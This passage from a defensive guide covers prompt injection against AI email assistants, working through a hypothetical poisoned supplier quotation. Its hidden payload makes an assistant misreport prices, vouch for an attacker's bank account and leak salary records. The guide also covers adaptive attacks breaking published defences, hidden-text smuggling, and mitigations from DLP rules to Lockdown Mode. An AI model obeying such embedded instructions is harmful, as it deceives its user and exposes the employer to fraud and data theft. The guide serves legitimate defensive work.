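When a maker can neither detect an attack nor rule out its effects, it can have the assistant ask the user for approval. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but Microsoft requires the user to approve the text and send it. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If so, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the model try another way.

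Approval works only if people read what they approve. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and OpenAI says frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking. Suppose Dana's assistant asks her to approve 20 actions a day, or 5,000 in a working year of 250 days, and perhaps one of those requests is malicious. If she reads one request in ten carefully, she has a 10 per cent chance of catching it.

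A targeted attack lowers that chance further. Dana expects to email her packaging supplier this week, so a request to approve such an email looks normal. The attacker chose the name and subject for that reason, and the only visible sign of the attack may be one wrong letter in the address.

The maker can make these confirmations more reliable by having the assistant ask less often and show more when it does. With labels like those in FIDES, the assistant could skip the question when every part of an action comes from Dana's own words. It could ask only in cases such as an address taken from an outside file, and tell her why: "This address comes from a PDF you received today. You have never written to it." Dana could answer that without rereading the whole email.

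Approval also has to come before the harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that approving a message before it is sent doesn't undo the assistant's reading of sensitive records or stop a leak by another route. The guide recommends never letting outside content alone authorise a consequential action. In its example, an assistant processing invoices finds that a subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing the subscription means signing a new contract, which nobody asked it to do. A spending limit alone wouldn't catch this, so the assistant also needs a rule that limits it to its assigned task.

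### Ready-made and adaptive attacks

Researchers commonly report attack success rates near zero for their defences, but these results have often not lasted. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The majority of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

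No one appears to have run a comparable test on the newer designs yet. Yu and colleagues used three ready-made attacks on tool-result parsing, and Costa and colleagues used one on FIDES. Peters-Gill and colleagues also used a benchmark's existing attacks. None of these succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, which they caution reflects the limits of the attacks more than the strength of the model. Their own attack on the connection between CaMeL agents is the closest to an adaptive test, and it succeeded. Anthropic has since published adaptive tests, but only of its own models and safeguards.

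The missing tests matter more for some designs than for others. Tool-result parsing depends on a model's judgement about what to extract, and an attacker can keep rewriting a payload until that judgement fails. Rewriting the payload doesn't help against a CaMeL program that has no step for sending email. The attacker would need to find a mistake in the labels, the rules or the software that enforces them. ChatMate's escape from the sandbox showed that such mistakes happen, but a maker can correct each one, and the correction works against every wording of the payload.

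### What the makers say they use

The large makers describe several layers of protection in their published accounts, rather than a single strong one. Microsoft's include the mail quarantine, Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, blocked images and links, and the user's approval. In July 2025, Microsoft described FIDES as research for its next generation of defences, not as part of a product. In February 2026, it said it was still adding protections to Copilot.

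OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. Safe Url is meant to stop the rest, and it also covers the Atlas browser and the Deep Research tool. Small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that asks for the user's consent when it detects unexpected communication. For Atlas, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that OpenAI uses the attacks its automated attacker finds to train the model and improve the safeguards around it.

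Google announced its known measures in 2025 in response to the calendar attacks. In the documents that the earlier test results come from, Anthropic says more about how well its models resist injections than about the controls around those models.

Neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's account describes a commercial assistant that, like CaMeL, sets its steps before it reads a file. A likely reason is that this design makes an assistant less useful. Customers notice every day when an assistant can no longer complete some tasks, but they may never notice an attack it prevented.

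### A false figure in the right place

None of these measures reliably protects Dana from a plausible false number. Spotlighting marks the whole quotation as outside text, including both true and false figures. An account number in a quotation gives a classifier no reason to flag it. A parser extracts the number because it has the right format. CaMeL lets the number fill the space the program left for it. FIDES labels the number untrusted but still shows it to her, because Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check their rules only before the assistant uses a tool. The Rule of Two also permits the answer, since the assistant hasn't changed or sent anything.

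The payload that hides the price rise is somewhat easier to resist. If the assistant has a model write an overall comparison, the payload only has to make the model write that prices are unchanged. If a program instead uses the quarantined model to extract each price and then calculates the difference itself, the payload has to make the model return a false number for every item. The product could also use ordinary software, not the model, to copy the relevant line of the PDF and show it beside each figure. Dana would then see the new price even if the model had reported the old one.

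A false account number needs a different check, because it does appear in the PDF. If the assistant can make payments, its maker can apply a stricter version of the rules in FIDES, which Costa and colleagues mention as an option. Both the decision to act and the details of the action must then come from a trusted source. The assistant would refuse to pay an account that appeared only in the quotation until someone had added it to the company's supplier records. This would also delay a payment to a genuine supplier that had changed banks, but suppliers rarely do that, so the delay is a small drawback.

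An assistant that can't make payments has no payment to refuse, but it can still compare the number with the supplier records and tell Dana that they differ. It can't check a new price this way, because the quotation is the only source for the price.

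## What recipients and their organisations can do

Dana and her employer can't retrain the model in her assistant or repair the servers it runs on. Only Microsoft could fix the flaws behind EchoLeak and ReLeak, and its customers learned about them after it had done so.

Recipients and their organisations control much of what the assistant reads and can open, and they decide what to do with its answers. Most of their measures therefore affect factors in the hypothetical calculation other than the model's chance of following a payload.

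### Keeping outside mail out of retrieval

An employer can stop the assistant from searching external emails. Microsoft has offered a rule for this in Copilot, as a preview, since June 2026. The rule is off by default, and an administrator sets it up in Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software. Once it is on, external emails stay in the inbox, but Copilot can't summarise or cite them. A roadmap entry by Microsoft (2026) put the rule's general release in July 2026, but Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) now gives June 2027.

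The rule seems to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot could no longer find a message from Google about payments once the rule was on. The rule also covers mail that arrived before the administrator switched it on, so people may get a different answer to a question they have asked before.

The rule is very inconvenient for Dana, because suppliers write to her from outside and she wants help with what they send. She will probably save the PDF and upload it to the assistant herself, which the rule doesn't prevent because it covers only emails. If she did this in a fifth of the cases where the assistant would otherwise have read the quotation, the chance of the assistant reading it would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and her overall risk would fall from 1.35 to 0.27 per cent.

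The rule has other gaps. According to Microsoft, it compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own domains and does not inspect the body of the email, so a supplier's email counts as internal once a colleague forwards it. Copilot can also still use a PDF that Dana saves to the company's file storage. Conversely, Office 365 for IT Pros found that the rule treats mail from a sister company as external if that company runs its own Microsoft 365 system.

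An employer can apply the rule to only some people by choosing them in the policy itself, as Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* describes. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests covering executives with an administrative unit, a defined group of accounts, but according to Microsoft's documentation that method can't be used for this kind of policy. The best candidates are people who handle sensitive data and get little useful mail from outside, such as a payroll clerk, who would lose less than Dana would.

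Google Calendar's known-senders setting does a similar job for invitations, though it leaves out genuine strangers as well.

### Limiting what the assistant can open

Copilot can open whatever its user can open, so an employer can limit what an attacker could steal by removing access that people don't need. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* relays this advice from Barracuda. If Dana once joined a hiring panel and can still read its folder of salary offers, so can her assistant. Removing her access to that folder may not make an attack less likely to succeed, but the attacker gets less from it. The work is tedious because somebody has to ask each department who still needs access to what, and people lose time when they are mistakenly locked out of files they need.

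Sensitivity labels give employers finer control. An employer can mark a file "Highly Confidential" and set a rule that makes Copilot ignore its contents, while Dana can still read it. According to Microsoft, the rule covers files in the company's SharePoint and OneDrive storage and emails sent since 1 January 2025, but not calendar invitations. Copilot may also still list a blocked file among its sources, which reveals that the file exists. The rule doesn't protect files that nobody has labelled. And if Dana's employer labels last year's quotation, her assistant can't make the comparison.

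Another Purview rule stops Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains something like a credit card number. It is of limited use against theft because it checks only the text that the user types. It wouldn't detect a number that a payload had made the assistant collect from the user's files.

A company can also keep two assistants, one that reads outside material but has no connection to mail or files, and one that handles confidential work but never receives anything from outside. Neither assistant then meets all the conditions for theft. The company has to pay for both, and staff have to remember which to use. Dana's comparison needs both outside and internal material, so she would have to give the first assistant a copy of last year's quotation and accept that an attacker might get it.

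### Screening mail for hidden text

An employer that runs its own mail gateway can remove invisible characters before a message reaches the filters or the assistant. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that Microsoft recommends this and regards such characters as a strong warning sign, because they are rare in ordinary mail. Some flag emojis also use them, so their presence alone doesn't justify blocking a message.

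The gateway can also compare the formatted and plain-text versions that many emails carry. IEEE Spectrum reports attacks in which the two were completely different. The recipient saw the formatted version, while the plain-text version contained an injection that an assistant could pick up. Newsletters often have careless plain-text versions, so this comparison will produce false alarms.

Removing hidden text lowers the chance that the payload reaches the model. Apollo Raines, a developer quoted by TecnoAndroid, thinks every provider should do it but calls it an arms race, since each new way of encoding text creates a new gap in the filtering.

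### Logs and harmless tests

Investigators need logs after an attack, though logs do little to prevent a first one. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit log lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot opened for each request and shows whether it read or changed them. The log also marks any item in which Microsoft's software detected an indirect injection. An unmarked item may still contain one, because Microsoft's classifiers have missed attacks before.

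Microsoft published a guide to investigating Copilot incidents in June 2026. According to TechInformed, the guide warns that the audit logs don't hold the full text of prompts and answers, so investigators have to get it through separate legal-search or data-security tools. Following the guide also requires licences for several Microsoft security products. Records of what staff ask an assistant can be very personal, so an employer should decide in advance who may read them and how long to keep them.

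An employer can check its settings with a distinctive phrase that contains no instruction. A tester emails the phrase to a test mailbox from an outside address, then asks the assistant an ordinary question about the email. If the phrase appears in the answer, the assistant reads outside mail. The tester can then check whether the email appears in the log. Repeating the test with an invitation, a forwarded message and an uploaded file would reveal most of the gaps in the outside-mail rule. The tests are worth repeating whenever the product changes.

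One such test is informative because the assistant either has access to outside mail or doesn't. Testing whether the model follows injected instructions takes many more attempts, because a model that followed 2 per cent of payloads would still pass a single test 98 times in 100. Infor.pl's *Pułapki w AI* describes a Polish teacher who gave her pupils an essay assignment containing a hidden request to include characters from *Breaking Bad*. Her husband wrote on X that the characters appeared in a third of the essays. But that one document went to a whole class of pupils, who presumably used several different assistants.

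### Barracuda's list and the five factors

Barracuda published recommendations along with its description of the October campaign. The table lists each one, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, with the factor it mainly lowers.

| Recommendation | Factor it lowers | Effect on Dana's poisoned quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Strip hidden elements and invisible characters | Followed by the model | Removes a hidden payload, leaves a visible one |
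| Detect language that overrides instructions | Delivered | Misses a payload that reads like business prose |
| Treat outside content as data, apart from instructions | Followed by the model | Helps, but the maker has to build it |
| Run the AI in a sandbox | Assistant able to act | Limits theft, has no effect on a false summary |
| Validate the output | Not stopped | Catches false prices only if someone compares them with the PDF |
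| Require human approval for payments and supplier changes | Not stopped | Stops the false account if the person checks it elsewhere |
| Monitor for repeated injection attempts | Delivered, for later emails | Little, if the attacker sends one email |

The list is sensible, and Barracuda admits that no single control would stop every variation. But nothing on it is meant to reduce the chance that the assistant reads a stranger's email, which is the factor an employer can change most easily. The magazine's summary also leaves out narrower permissions, which Barracuda had recommended in August. Several items are jobs for a software maker. For example, a company that buys Copilot can't decide how its model separates data from instructions.

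Approval of payments and supplier changes is the most valuable measure for Dana, provided it meets the condition in the table. If a manager approves the new account because of a supplier confirmation in the assistant's summary, the approval adds no independent check.

### What Dana can do herself

Before changing a supplier's bank details, Dana should call someone she already knows at the supplier, on a number that didn't come from the email requesting the change. Replying to the email isn't enough, even if the address is genuine. In *Your email knows where your money is*, Chadha describes a Barracuda simulation in which the attacker used a chief executive's real mailbox to ask the finance team to change the account for a $247,500 payment. A forwarding rule kept the team's replies away from the chief executive, so the attacker could have answered any question the team emailed.

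Dana should also open the original before she acts on a summary. In a test by Forcepoint's Gibney, hidden text completely replaced an email's real content in the summary, according to ReversingLabs. ThreatCluster's *AI Email Summarizers Vulnerable to Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the altered summaries included inflated invoice amounts and wrong dates, and that every attempt worked. The summariser had no protection, so the success rate is weak evidence about commercial products, but errors like these would hurt Dana. If she is about to sign because a summary says prices haven't changed, she should check the page with the prices, but she needn't reread the whole file.

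It's safer to keep a stranger's file and confidential work in separate sessions. Dana can compare the quotations in one chat and discuss salaries in another, so that the payload and the salaries aren't in the same context. The separation is only partial, though. If the assistant is still connected to her mailbox, a payload in the first chat can make it search for the salaries, and a saved memory can carry an instruction into the second chat. She can avoid the first problem by using an assistant with no connections, and the second by switching off its memory.

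Finally, she should report odd answers, such as a summary that mentions something she can't find in the document, or a proposal to contact someone she didn't name. Her report may be the only warning a colleague gets. Tom Gould, a security director at the consultancy West Monroe, told IT Brew that user reports should supplement AI-based mail filters, because "AI shouldn't be the only thing deciding whether something is safe".

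### Pasting a document as plain text

Anyone can check for some kinds of hidden text without special software. Infor.pl recommends selecting everything in the document, copying it into a plain text editor such as Notepad, and comparing the result with the page. Pasting removes the formatting, so white text on a white page becomes visible. If Notepad shows a paragraph that isn't visible in the original quotation, Dana should stop and report it.

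Infor.pl notes that the check covers only text that the program lets the user select and copy. It can miss several things that an assistant might still read:

- comments and file properties, which lie outside the selectable text
- words inside a picture
- invisible characters, which may survive the paste but still not show on the screen
- the plain-text version of an email, when Dana copies from the formatted one
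- a payload in visible type, which looks the same in both places

A clean result therefore rules out only the simplest hiding methods. The check is also slow for long files. PDFs with tables often paste in a jumbled order, so some differences will be harmless.

Infor.pl also suggests asking the model to list any instructions addressed to an AI and to treat them as part of the document, but warns that the model may miss or misread a passage. This request also puts the payload into the model's context, so Dana should try it only with an assistant that can't reach her mail. Infor.pl's remaining suggestion, to ask for the passage behind each judgement and check it, is more useful for everyday work. An assistant that falsely reported unchanged prices would have to cite a price list showing that they had changed.

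### Protective modes

People who face a higher risk than Dana may accept a much less useful assistant. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intends the mode for executives and security teams at prominent organisations and considers it unnecessary for most people (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026).

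ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode closes routes by which data could leave. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, doesn't fetch images from the web, and can't download files. The mode also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, which lets ChatGPT carry out tasks on websites. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful.

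On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and changes to connected apps where these conflict with its protections. In a company's managed workspace, the administrator chooses which apps stay on. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* advises against allowing any app the company doesn't trust, and against letting even a trusted app write where an attacker might see the result. Assigning staff to the mode while leaving all their apps connected therefore protects them only partly.

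OpenAI doesn't claim that the mode prevents all theft, since data could still leave through an enabled app or an undiscovered method. The mode also doesn't change how memory and file uploads work. It would give Dana good protection against losing her employer's documents, but if she uploaded the poisoned quotation, it wouldn't stop the payload from making ChatGPT falsely report unchanged prices. A user can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient, but someone in a hurry could do so for a file that needs the protection.

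### The quotation arrives twice

Suppose the payload in Dana's quotation tells the assistant to hide the price rise, vouch for the attacker's bank account, and find the salary list and send it out, and the model follows all of these instructions.

In the first version, Dana takes no special measures. She asks her usual assistant for the comparison. It reports that prices are unchanged and the new account is confirmed, while the salary list leaks through a flaw nobody knows about. She signs the quotation, which looks like a good deal, and updates the supplier's record. Her company then sends the next monthly payment, about $33,000, to the attacker. The real supplier asks about the missing payment some weeks later.

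In the second version, she gives the two PDFs to an assistant that has no access to her mailbox or the company's files. It still gives the same false comparison, but it can't find the salary list. She opens the new price list before signing and sees the 9 per cent rise, which makes her doubt the rest of the answer. She also calls the supplier before changing its account, and the supplier says that it hasn't changed banks or sent a quotation.

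People don't always keep to such habits. The next table adds invented failure rates to the earlier calculation, in which a false comparison reaches Dana 4.5 per cent of the time and she opens the original file half the time. With the measures in place, she still uses her usual assistant one time in five, skips the price list one in ten, and skips the call one in twenty. Whenever she doesn't call, her company's other checks stop half of the false payments.

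| Harm | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| The salary list leaves | 1.35% | 0.27% |
| Dana believes that prices are unchanged | 2.25% | 0.45% |
| The company pays the attacker because of the summary | 2.25% | 0.11% |

Each measure protects against one harm and does little against the others. The call is more useful than its row shows, because the false account number is in the PDF whether or not the model follows the payload. Dana might have copied the number from the PDF without the assistant's help, and the call stops that fraud too.

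### How much vigilance is fair to ask

Raines observes that people have learned to distrust email but not their AI assistants. He concludes that protection has to be built into the tools, together with human approval of payments. Microsoft's training scenario for security teams supports him. In it, a finance analyst receives a link to a trusted news site and asks her assistant for a summary, unaware that the link itself contains hidden text. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* points out that she has entered nothing unsafe and that the misleading result can still look reliable. Telling her to be careful wouldn't give her anything to look for.

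General suspicion also takes a lot of time. If Dana received 20 outside documents a day and spent three minutes pasting each into Notepad, she would use an hour a day, or 250 hours in a working year. Nearly every check would find nothing, and people stop doing checks like that. If one supplier a month changed its bank details and Dana spent ten minutes calling to confirm each change, the calls would take two hours a year.

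It is fair to ask Dana to make a few checks when she sees something she can recognise, such as a new account number or a contract to sign, provided her employer gives her the time and doesn't rebuke her for delaying a payment. The plain-text check is reasonable for an unexpected file from a stranger, but not for every file. It isn't fair to expect her to notice an injection that the assistant maker's classifier missed, or to blame her for asking the assistant about her mail when her employer bought it for that purpose. Blaming her would also give the next person who gets an odd answer a reason not to report it.

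### When an answer looks wrong

If money has already gone, Dana's employer should call the bank before doing anything else. Otherwise this order loses the least evidence:

1. **Preserve the item.** Keep the original email with its attachments, a copy of the assistant's answer, and the time of the request. Nobody should ask the assistant about the email again, since that could bring the payload back into the context. Forwarding it to a colleague could do the same to the colleague's assistant, and the outside-mail rule would treat the copy as internal.
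2. **Stop the assistant's access.** Disconnect it from mail, files and other apps. Closing the chat isn't enough, as ReLeak showed, and neither is a new password.
3. **Copy its memory, then clear it.** Microsoft (2026) says Copilot records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs, which can help date a suspicious note. If nobody can tell which notes are genuine, it is safer to delete them all and let Dana enter her preferences again.
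4. **Review what it did.** Start from the first time the log shows the assistant opening the item, which may be weeks before the odd answer. List what else it opened, then check sent mail, calendar changes, new files and forwarding rules. Look also at what Dana did on the strength of its answers, including payments and changes to supplier records.
5. **Search other mailboxes.** Look for the sender, the attachment and distinctive phrases, and remove any copies from the assistant's search index as well as from the mail. Microsoft also lets security teams list files that its software flagged for injection while people were using Copilot. An attacker may have reworded the text for each recipient, so a search for exact copies can miss some.
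6. **Notify the people affected.** The real supplier needs to know that someone is using its name, and colleagues who deal with it need to know what to look for. The assistant's maker should get the preserved email, because only the maker can repair the product. If personal data may have left, the company's lawyers have to establish quickly whether it must inform a regulator or the people concerned, and by what deadline.
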